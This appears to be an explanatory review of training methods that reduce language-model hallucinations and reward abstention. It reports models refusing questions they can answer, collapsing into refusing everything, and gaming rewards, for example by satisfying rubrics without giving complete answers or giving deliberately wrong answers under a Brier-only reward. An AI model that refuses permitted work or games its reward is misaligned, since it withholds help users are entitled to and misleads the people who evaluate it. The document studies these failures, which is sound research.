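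The team measured the finished model's unsupported claims with HealthBench-Hallu, which runs the fact verifier on answers to HealthBench questions. They compared it with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) at its high setting and Baichuan-M2 (September 2025). The combined rate counts a refuted claim as 1 and an uncertain one as a half.

| | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Combined rate |
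|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |

The penalty cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. Baichuan-M3 has a lower combined rate of refuted and uncertain claims than GPT-5.2 only because fewer of its claims are uncertain. Its share of refuted claims is slightly higher.

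In the team's tests, its claim extractor found about 47 claims per answer. Even at these low rates, a Baichuan-M3 answer of that length would contain about one refuted claim and one uncertain claim.

The results don't include the number of claims per answer before and after the penalty, which would show whether the model diluted its errors by adding claims or left claims out. Dilution could account for the whole fall only if the model made 84% more claims, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation, but it could have contributed.

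HealthBench can help detect some omissions. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76% of its criteria check that something is present in an answer, and 22.5% check that something is absent. But HealthBench resembles Baichuan-M3's training reward, which also used rubrics graded by a language model. A model that has learned to satisfy rubrics may therefore score well on HealthBench without giving equally complete answers in practice.

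How well any such test detects omissions depends on its rubric. In *IatroBench*, a step-by-step evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 answers, but the main AI judge found none in 87% of them. Two doctors using the same rubric agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the rubric caused the judge to miss these omissions, since it treated a refusal as nearly harmless if the refusal referred the patient to usable help. An independent check of Baichuan-M3 would need doctors to list what each answer should contain and count what the penalty had removed.

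The team also checked whether the model's claims matched its apparent internal beliefs. After training with the penalty, 88.3% of supported claims matched, and the share of refuted claims that matched rose to 44.9%. The team infers that the penalty taught the model to stay within its existing knowledge rather than teaching it new facts, and that most remaining errors are honest mistakes. The first inference is plausible, but the second is unsupported because fewer than half of the refuted claims matched the model's apparent beliefs.

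Baichuan has since released a successor, M4. A June news report, *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026), cites company figures that give M4 a HealthBench score of 68.6 and a factual error rate of 3.3%, against 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The report puts GPT-5.5 more than 10 points behind M4 on HealthBench. That is below the score *Baichuan-M3* reports for the older GPT-5.2, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

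### Mistakes in the verifier and its cache

To make it practical to check thousands of claims at every training step, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5 at extracting claims. The smaller model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so errors in the rest could go unpenalised. The final evaluation used GPT-5 itself, which makes it unlikely that the improvement came mainly from errors shifting into claims the smaller model missed.

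*Baichuan-M3* does not compare the verifier's labels with doctors' judgments, and other automated judges have performed poorly in medicine. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in mental-health chatbots' answers. o3 found every omission, but only 18.6% of the omissions it flagged were real. Baichuan's verifier searches medical sources and may do much better. Baichuan's training also penalises uncertain claims as heavily as refuted ones, which could discourage correct advice about rare conditions with little published evidence.

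A further risk comes from the cache, which stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims that are identical or similar in meaning. As it grew, it supplied about 80% of verdicts and cut external searches by roughly 85%. The team acknowledges that the cache may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. For example, patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal. Two claims that are identical except that one says "week" and the other "day" could be similar enough to share a verdict.

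The team says that its grouping and weighting of claims deals with this problem, but those steps also rely on similarity of meaning, so they could merge the same two claims. The team did not measure how often the cache returned a wrong verdict, or test dosage errors separately. The HealthBench-Hallu evaluation ran a new search for every claim, so cache errors cannot have directly improved the reported rates. But those rates average over all claims, so a rare fatal dosage error counts no more than a mistaken detail about diet.

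## Paying a model to say "I don't know"

On short factual questions, developers can weigh errors against missing answers without a rubric. They only have to choose rewards for a right answer, a wrong one and an abstention. The binary reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues gave an abstention the same score as a right answer. Other teams have rewarded abstentions less than right answers and tested how the size of that reward affects the model's behavior.

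Researchers train models to say "I don't know" because instructions have little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models still typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns c points, a wrong one w and an abstention a, then answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. This is more than a when

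p > (a − w) ÷ (c − w)

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 82% for λ = 4.5 and 90% for λ = 9. At λ = 9, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would lose it one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

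Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged, so experiments that use different scales can be compared. If a wrong answer earns −1, the threshold equals (1 + a) ÷ 2, and if it earns 0, the threshold equals a.

The rule describes a model that knows its own chances and always takes the better option. Training guarantees neither.

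### Four payments on medical questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the reward for abstaining ranged from −0.5 to 0.3.

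| Payment | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
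| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Neither model abstained at −0.5, which is consistent with Chow's rule. A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing.

Jha and colleagues report that training with the highest reward for saying "I don't know" cut Qwen's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. The 32.5% comes from the untrained model without an "I don't know" option, and offering that option alone reduced wrong answers to 27.3%. Training then lowered wrong answers by 17.0 percentage points and right answers by 17.4, so it helped only if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points could be due to chance.

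Trained with a reward of 0.3 points for each abstention, Granite abstained on every question and earned 0.30 points per question. The version trained with no reward for abstaining was right on 71% of the few questions it attempted. With the 0.3 reward, the same behaviour would have earned 0.32 points per question, so abstaining on every question was close to the best this model could do.

How often a model abstains depends on its behaviour before reinforcement learning as well as on the reward for abstaining. Granite almost never abstained on a set of mathematics problems before training. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left its abstention rate at 0%, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues also used the same reward to train a copy that they had first fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong,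 and that copy abstained on 81% of the problems.

### Search agents that stop searching

An even smaller reward for abstaining can make a model stop answering when it has to search for its answers. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, so the confidence threshold for answering equals the reward for abstaining. Some runs started from the original model and others from a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

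| Starting point | Payment | Right | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Original model | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Original model | 0.10 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Original model | 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.40 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
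| Fine-tuned copy | 0.60 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

Low accuracy early in training could explain the collapse. If the original model got fewer than 5% of questions right at that stage, refusing would bring more reward than answering, and the model would stop searching before it had learned to search well. Zhang and colleagues don't report early accuracy, but they had removed training questions that the model failed in every trial run. If those trials used the original model and, like training, 16 attempts per question, the model had answered each remaining question correctly in at least one attempt, or 6% of the time.

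Low average accuracy is also not enough to cause a collapse. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned copy was right 53% of the time, below both the 60% and 80% thresholds, yet it ended up refusing fewer than half the questions.

GRPO may be part of the cause. It divides rewards by their spread within a group, so if a group contains one refusal and 15 wrong answers, the refusal gets the same boost whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.80. Suppose the model is right in 10% of its attempts, twice the 5% threshold. About a fifth of groups with one refusal and 15 answers would then contain no right answer. In those groups the refusal would score 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, while in the others it would score only about 0.2 below. Refusals would therefore become more common even though the average reward for answering is twice as high. By this calculation, the first refusals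 are reinforced whenever accuracy is below about 16%, rather than 5%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows in a related analysis that such scaling can override the intended penalty when answers are rare.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to "lazy refusal", since refusing is much easier than carrying out several searches. They prevented it by setting the reward for refusing each question according to how often an earlier model had answered it correctly. In their preferred setting, refusing a question that the earlier model got right half the time earned 0.13, and refusing one it got right 5% of the time earned 0.45. All refusal rewards fell if the model being trained started refusing more often than expected. Trained this way, the original model got 45.9% of questions right and refused 24.6%. The fine-tuned copy got 52.9%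 right and refused 19.2%, with an accuracy of 66.2% when it answered. It did better on all three measures than the copy trained with a fixed refusal reward of 0.20.

Apart from the adjustment for excess refusals, a model following Chow's rule would make the same choices under this scheme as under a fixed reward of about 0.25 for saying "I don't know". The improvement therefore probably comes from steadier training rather than a better threshold.

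### Penalising refusals of answerable questions

Some questions, such as a mathematics problem with a missing condition, have no answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Refusing an unanswerable question earned 0.3 points, or 1 if the model also identified what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and a refusal lost 0, 0.5 or 1 point.

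The model therefore has to judge whether a question can be answered. Suppose it would get half the answerable questions right and can always identify what is missing from the unanswerable ones. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when the question has more than a 33% chance of being unanswerable. With a penalty of 1, the threshold rises to 60%.

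| Penalty for refusing an answerable question | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Answerable: accuracy when answering | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 60.1% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 72.3% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 74.0% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model refused unanswerable questions most often but gave fewer right answers than before training. A penalty of 1 raised accuracy on answerable questions by 11 points and lowered correct refusals by 14.

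### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Meta, is the most successful use of a fixed reward for abstaining. The team gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets λ at 1 and the threshold for answering at 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents.

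On CRAG with documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The table gives averages over all four benchmarks and includes models trained with an accuracy-only reward, which treats abstentions as errors.

| | Before: right | Before: wrong | Accuracy-only: right | Accuracy-only: wrong | TruthRL: right | TruthRL: wrong | TruthRL: abstained |
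|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1% | 53.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7% | 61.4% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

TruthRL cut errors by more than 30 points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only one and fell by 1 to 4 points in the others. Compared with accuracy-only training, it produced 6 to 10 points fewer right answers but 29 to 58 points fewer wrong ones, which is a better result unless errors are nearly harmless. Without documents, Qwen trained with TruthRL abstained on more than two thirds of questions, but the accuracy-only version attempted nearly all of them and got just 29% right. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could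 answer, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the accuracy-only version answered nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the payment for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Payment | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74.5% |
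| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76.2% |

Abstention rose gradually, with no collapse. They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the highest share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But training with a reward of 0 maximizes that same measure, so the result is unsurprising. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher.

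The same reward did cause a collapse when a simple rule-based verifier replaced the language model that checked answers. The trained model answered only 3.6% of the questions, all incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A likely reason is that the rules rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a verifier accepts half of all right answers, even a model that is always right has only a 50% chance of getting the point, and abstaining earns as much reward on average as answering.

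Chow's rule already accounts for a question's difficulty through p, the model's chance of being right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, nonetheless object that TruthRL's threshold stays at 50% however hard the question is. They propose a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, but this exceeds the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below 50%, so the threshold doesn't change. Their final method applies this term as a correction after GRPO has scaled the rewards. It handled abstention better than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same overall accuracy.

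### Which abstentions are worth having

Abstaining helps if the model would have been wrong and hurts if it would have been right. A developer should accept up to λ lost right answers for each error avoided, which means one when λ is 1 and nine when λ is 9.

Plotting accuracy when answering against coverage shows how well a model chooses when to abstain. If a model abstains at random, its coverage falls but its accuracy stays the same, because the questions it still answers are as hard as before. If it abstains on questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises as coverage falls. In the earlier example of three models with the same error rate, C is as accurate when answering as the starting model, and B is much more accurate.

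Raising TruthRL's reward for saying "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 lowered coverage by 8.6 points and raised accuracy when answering by 6.3. Of the answers lost, 87% were wrong. Raising the reward to 0.5 lowered coverage by another 9.7 points and raised accuracy by less than 2. Only 37% of the answers lost in this second step were wrong, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 1.7.

In *Abstain-R1*, removing the penalty for refusing answerable questions reduced the share of those questions the model answered from 80% to 64%, but its accuracy when it answered barely changed. The extra refusals were therefore no better than random at avoiding wrong answers, though the model also refused more unanswerable questions.

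Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different values of λ and tested them on difficult mathematics problems. The model trained with λ = 0 almost never abstained and was right 88.6% of the time. With λ = 1, the model answered about 94% of problems and got 93% of those right. Compared with λ = 0, the share of all problems answered correctly fell by one percentage point, and the share answered wrongly fell by five. With λ = 10, the model answered 66% of problems and got 95.8% of those right. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced right answers by 25 points and wrong answers by only 3.5. That is a gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, but a loss if it is five times the reward.

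On logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 abstained on everything. The model trained at λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. A developer who had stopped that run at step 80 would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was too high.

The plot can also show whether a model is worth using at all. Its score per question is

coverage × ((1 + λ) × accuracy when answering − λ)

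This score is negative whenever a model's accuracy on the questions it answers is below Chow's threshold. At λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%, so all three TruthRL models in the experiment on rewarding abstention would score worse than a model that always abstains.

A test needs enough questions that the model should answer, or indiscriminate refusal can look like good judgment. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) describes a small, single-author experiment that trained models to reject causal claims the evidence did not support. An automatic judge scored a control model trained on scrambled labels at 56% for handling flawed claims correctly. But this model also rejected 91% of sound claims, compared with 1% for the properly trained model.

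### Goodhart's law or a badly set price

If the error rate is the only target, a model that never answers gets a perfect score, which is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. Rewarding right answers as well removes that flaw. If the error penalty λ equals the actual harm of an error and the verifier is accurate, the average reward is the goal itself, and a high rate of abstention may be what the developer should want.

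When λ is wrong, the reward for abstaining is badly set, and the developer can fix it by changing one number. This is mostly what happened when Granite abstained on every question at a reward of 0.3, because a weak model could score hardly any higher by answering. The problem with the rule-based verifier in *TruthRL* is closer to Goodhart's law. It seems likely that the verifier rejected valid answers. If so, the reward no longer measured whether the model was right, and no reward for abstaining could fully fix that.

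Neither explanation fits the search agents that collapsed into refusing every question when each refusal earned 0.05 points. The same model trained without a reward for refusing would have earned about 0.49 points per question under the same scoring. The scoring correctly ranked refusing everything far below answering, but training failed to find the better behaviour. Lowering the reward for refusing from 0.20 to 0.05 did not help, but first teaching the model to search did.

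## Penalties for wrong answers that silence correct ones

Zhang and colleagues' search agents learned to refuse every question, although answering would have earned them far more reward. Che and colleagues explain mathematically how such a collapse can happen when wrong answers are penalized. Under certain conditions, training teaches a model to refuse even the questions it nearly always gets right.

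Suppose a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5 points. By Chow's rule, answering then raises the expected score only when accuracy is above 82%. If a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 20% of the time on the hard half, it gains an average of 0.45 points by answering an easy question and loses 3.4 by answering a hard one.

| Behaviour | Average score per question |
|---|---|
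| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.225 |

Most models start out answering nearly everything. Training should move this model to the third row, but it can get stuck at the second.

### How answering dies out

A change to a model's parameters usually affects its behaviour on many questions at once. In the extreme case, the model has a single tendency to answer, and it answers every question with the same probability a. Each training step then moves the log-odds of answering in proportion to

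a × (1 − a) × (average score of an answer)

The average score of an answer is −1.475. The easy questions raise the model's tendency to answer, but the hard ones lower it several times as strongly, so the model answers fewer questions of both kinds.

The factor a(1 − a) appears because the model learns by comparing answers with abstentions. If it almost never answers, it has few answers to compare, and learning slows.

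| Probability of answering | Right | Wrong | Average score | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.5% | 40.5% | −1.33 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% | −0.74 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.55% | 0.45% | −0.015 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.055% | 0.045% | −0.0015 | 0.001 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, although the model gets no better at choosing what to answer. The rise slows because the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

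One might expect a KL penalty to prevent this, but the pull it exerts on the tendency to answer is

a × (1 − a) × β × (distance from the starting log-odds)

This contains the same factor, so the penalty's pull weakens along with the reward's push. In the example, the two balance only when β times the distance equals 1.475. If the model starts at a = 90% and β is 0.05, a fairly strong penalty, they balance when the model answers about one question in 700 billion.

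The total KL penalty for silence is also small. For a model that starts by answering 90% of the time, it is 2.3β, or about 0.12 points at β = 0.05, while silence improves the score by 1.33 points. Standard fine-tuning averages the KL penalty over the trained model's responses. Che and colleagues point out that averaging it over the starting model's responses would work better, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model often gave.

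### Three conditions for a collapse

Real models have some sense of which questions they can answer, so Che and colleagues analyse a model whose tendency to answer has two parts. One is a baseline shared by all questions, and the other depends on an internal signal of how likely the model is to be right. In this model, a collapse requires three things:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
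- All questions share the same baseline and the same signal, and the signal has a limited range, so it can lift the easy questions only so far above the hard ones.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For instance, with λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the example model's average accuracy is 55%, so answering every question earns points. If the model had a separate tendency to answer each question, that tendency would rise for easy questions and fall for hard ones.

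The model can recover from the collapse. It keeps learning to give its internal signal more weight, so the few answers it still gives are increasingly to easy questions, and eventually the average push turns positive. But the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. In one simulation, the push turned positive after about 11,500 units of time, and abstaining remained the most likely response to every question until about 33,000. With a weaker signal, the model had not recovered after 10 million units.

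### The test on Qwen models

To test the theory on a real language model, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, again with a threshold of 82%. The model got four-fifths of the training questions right only 15% to 35% of the time, and the other fifth at least 90% of the time. It had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer.

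In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

The model could still produce the correct answers. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In each run, they confirmed statistically that accuracy stayed above the 82% threshold at every check for at least 432 of the 500 questions.

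A control run shows that the rewards from the hard questions caused the collapse. The run ignored those rewards but used the same questions and random numbers, and it kept the KL penalty on every question. The median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every check.

At the end of training, the researchers also measured how strongly each part of the objective was still changing the model. In the collapsed models, the reward's gradient was zero and the KL penalty's was less than a billionth. The control's reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

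Only one run of the experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model. This model was more cautious to begin with, and when it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median rose to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it knew. In the matching control, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.000.

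These models had to decide whether to answer before writing anything else, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The experiment therefore shows that the collapse can happen in a real network, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

### Reading the training curves

Che and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward as a separate problem, because they train on the score they want to improve, not on a proxy for it. As with the search agents, the fault in their case is in how the model learns.

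Goodhart's law applies when a developer uses the training curves to judge whether the model is learning when to answer. In the worked example, the best possible improvement is 1.7 points, from −1.475 to 0.225. A model that simply stops answering gains 1.475 points, or 87% of that improvement. A developer who didn't know the best possible score would probably mistake that curve for successful training. In the Qwen experiment, the average reward rose over the first stretch of training in two of the three runs, and in the third the collapse finished before that stretch did.

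The error rate is even more misleading, because it falls from 45% to zero in the silent model, while the ideal model still gets 5% of all questions wrong.

Overall coverage can also mislead for a time. When 80% of the questions are too hard, coverage should fall to about 20%, but the coverage of a model that is learning to answer nothing also passes through 20% as it falls to zero. Coverage on a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly when forced to answer is a better check. In the Qwen runs, it would have revealed the problem by step 10.

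### How GRPO can turn any penalty into 1

GRPO usually divides scores by their spread within a group, and Che and colleagues also show how this can erase the penalty a developer has chosen.

Suppose a group contains 15 abstentions and one wrong answer, with λ = 4.5. The average score is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so the wrong answer has a normalized score of (−4.5 + 0.28) ÷ 1.09 = −3.87. With λ = 1, the average is −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, and the wrong answer again gets −3.87. A single right answer among 15 abstentions gets +3.87.

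Once answers are so rare that few groups contain more than one, right and wrong answers carry equal weight. Training then reinforces answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, as if the penalty λ were 1. At λ = 4.5, this means training reinforces answers that lose points on average for every question with an accuracy between 50% and 82%. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, but training makes the model more likely to give it.

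When answers are common, the division changes the strength of the push but not its direction, so the model learns to answer such questions less often. If the model's tendency to answer were independent for each question, the opposing pushes would balance at an answer rate that depends on group size. With groups of 16, the model would answer these questions in very roughly one attempt in 16, whatever λ the developer chose.

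An experiment with a small decision component trained on top of a frozen Qwen model confirmed the effect. When answers were rare, changing λ did not affect the direction or size of the updates. Enlarging the groups from 64 to 256 attempts lowered the answer rate below which this happened by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

In this case the proxy does differ from the goal, because the division makes training optimize a different score from the one the developer wrote down. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this gap but does not prevent the collapse. The models in the full Qwen experiment stopped answering even though it used no such division.

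### Mathematics problems and a race against silence

Being free to choose when to abstain matters less than one might expect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a similar collapse when they let Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct work through school mathematics problems before giving either a number or "I don't know". Before reinforcement learning, 70.1% of its answers to the training problems were right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when the penalty is λ = 0.701 ÷ 0.299 = 2.34. The researchers trained models with penalties above and below this value, using GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards.

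| Penalty, as a multiple of 2.34 | λ | Accuracy needed | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At λ = 9.4, four times the threshold penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty that large justifies abstaining on many problems, but not on ones the model had solved every time.

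At 1.25 times the threshold penalty, answering everything also lost points at first, but the model kept answering. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had risen above the 75% needed to break even. At the highest penalty, accuracy rose to 77% in one run and 80% in the other, short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the model must become accurate enough before it stops trying.

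An experiment tested this explanation on a logic task, where a model could either make an attempt that a program would check or give an unchecked verdict for a guaranteed reward. It compared the checked reward with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Their expected values were equal at the start, but only the checked reward's rose as the model improved. When an attempt's expected reward started at 95% of the guaranteed reward, all four models trained with the checked reward recovered from an early decline, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed.

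Mohamadi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles fit this account fairly well. Their model trained without a penalty got about 84% of puzzles right and 16% wrong, so answering every puzzle would break even at λ ≈ 5. The models trained at λ = 1, 2 and 5 learned to abstain selectively. Above the break-even point, the model trained at λ = 10 stopped answering temporarily, and the one trained at λ = 20 stopped and did not resume.

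The mathematics results show that a penalty can make answering every problem lose points without causing a collapse. At λ = 10, answering every problem would have lost points, but the model still answered two thirds of them.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided a collapse because it used λ = 1 and probably trained on questions that the model could answer often enough. That may not explain the results without retrieved documents, where TruthRL's Qwen model at first got far fewer than half of the test questions right and still answered almost a third of them after training. If its training questions were about as hard, answering everything lost points there too.

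### Paying too much for finding bugs

A reward can also overcorrect a shared tendency. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to judge whether short Python programs were correct. Half the programs contained a bug. The verdict "correct" always earned 0.3 points, even for a buggy program, because tests can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. "Buggy" earned points only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

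The table compares different rewards for a confirmed bug. The first column gives the average reward for reporting a bug in a buggy program, at the model's initial success rate, divided by the 0.3 points for "correct".

| Relative payment | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
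| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

When the relative reward for finding a bug was 3, both models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. They did this even though calling a correct program buggy earned nothing and accepting it earned 0.3 points. The high reward for finding real bugs had made them more likely to call any program buggy.

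In the Qwen model, an update based on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy ones 89% as far as an update based on other buggy programs did. In Phi, the figure was 99%. This is direct evidence that updates carry over between questions in the way Che and colleagues assume. When Qwen was trained only on buggy programs, it was calling every program buggy by step 30, including the correct ones.

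As with abstention, the problem is hard to detect from the average reward. The reported rates imply that the Qwen model's average reward at the highest relative reward setting rose from roughly 0.47 to 0.51 points per program. The version trained at a relative reward of 2 would have earned about 0.52 if scored the same way, so rejecting correct programs brought no benefit even as measured by the reward. Each of these code results comes from a single run.

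### Training confidence and applying the threshold later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove the option of abstaining during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence s, a number between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2y + 1 − (y − s)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. It rewards a model for reporting its actual chance of being right. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 points when it reports 0.7 and 0.30 when it reports 1. The developer introduces abstention only after training, by withholding any answer with a reported confidence below Chow's threshold. Since the model answers every training question, it always gets feedback on whether it was right, and the learning signal for its confidence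 does not fade.

The term 2y prevents another form of reward hacking. If the reward contained only the Brier part, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 confidence would average 0.76 points, but it could get 1 by always giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Adding 2y raises the model's average to 1.56 when it tries to answer correctly and reports 0.4, while the reward for deliberately wrong answers stays at 1. The weight on correctness has to be greater than 1 to remove this incentive completely.

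In a simulation of the two-group example, the best possible policy with a strong internal signal answered 47% of questions and earned 0.199 points per question. The model trained to report its confidence answered 44% and earned 0.194. The model trained with abstention as an option answered no questions.

The researchers then applied the repair to the Qwen models, with the same mix of questions as before.

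| | Coverage of easy questions | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1.5B, after (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7B, after (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The Brier loss is the average of (y − s)², so lower is better. All three measures improved, and no run collapsed. However, the loss also falls when a model becomes more accurate. If the accuracy and the loss refer to the same questions, a model that always reported its average accuracy as s would have had a loss of about 0.21 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the models learned to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The results also don't include the share of wrong answers that passed the 82% threshold, which a developer would need to calculate the score in use.

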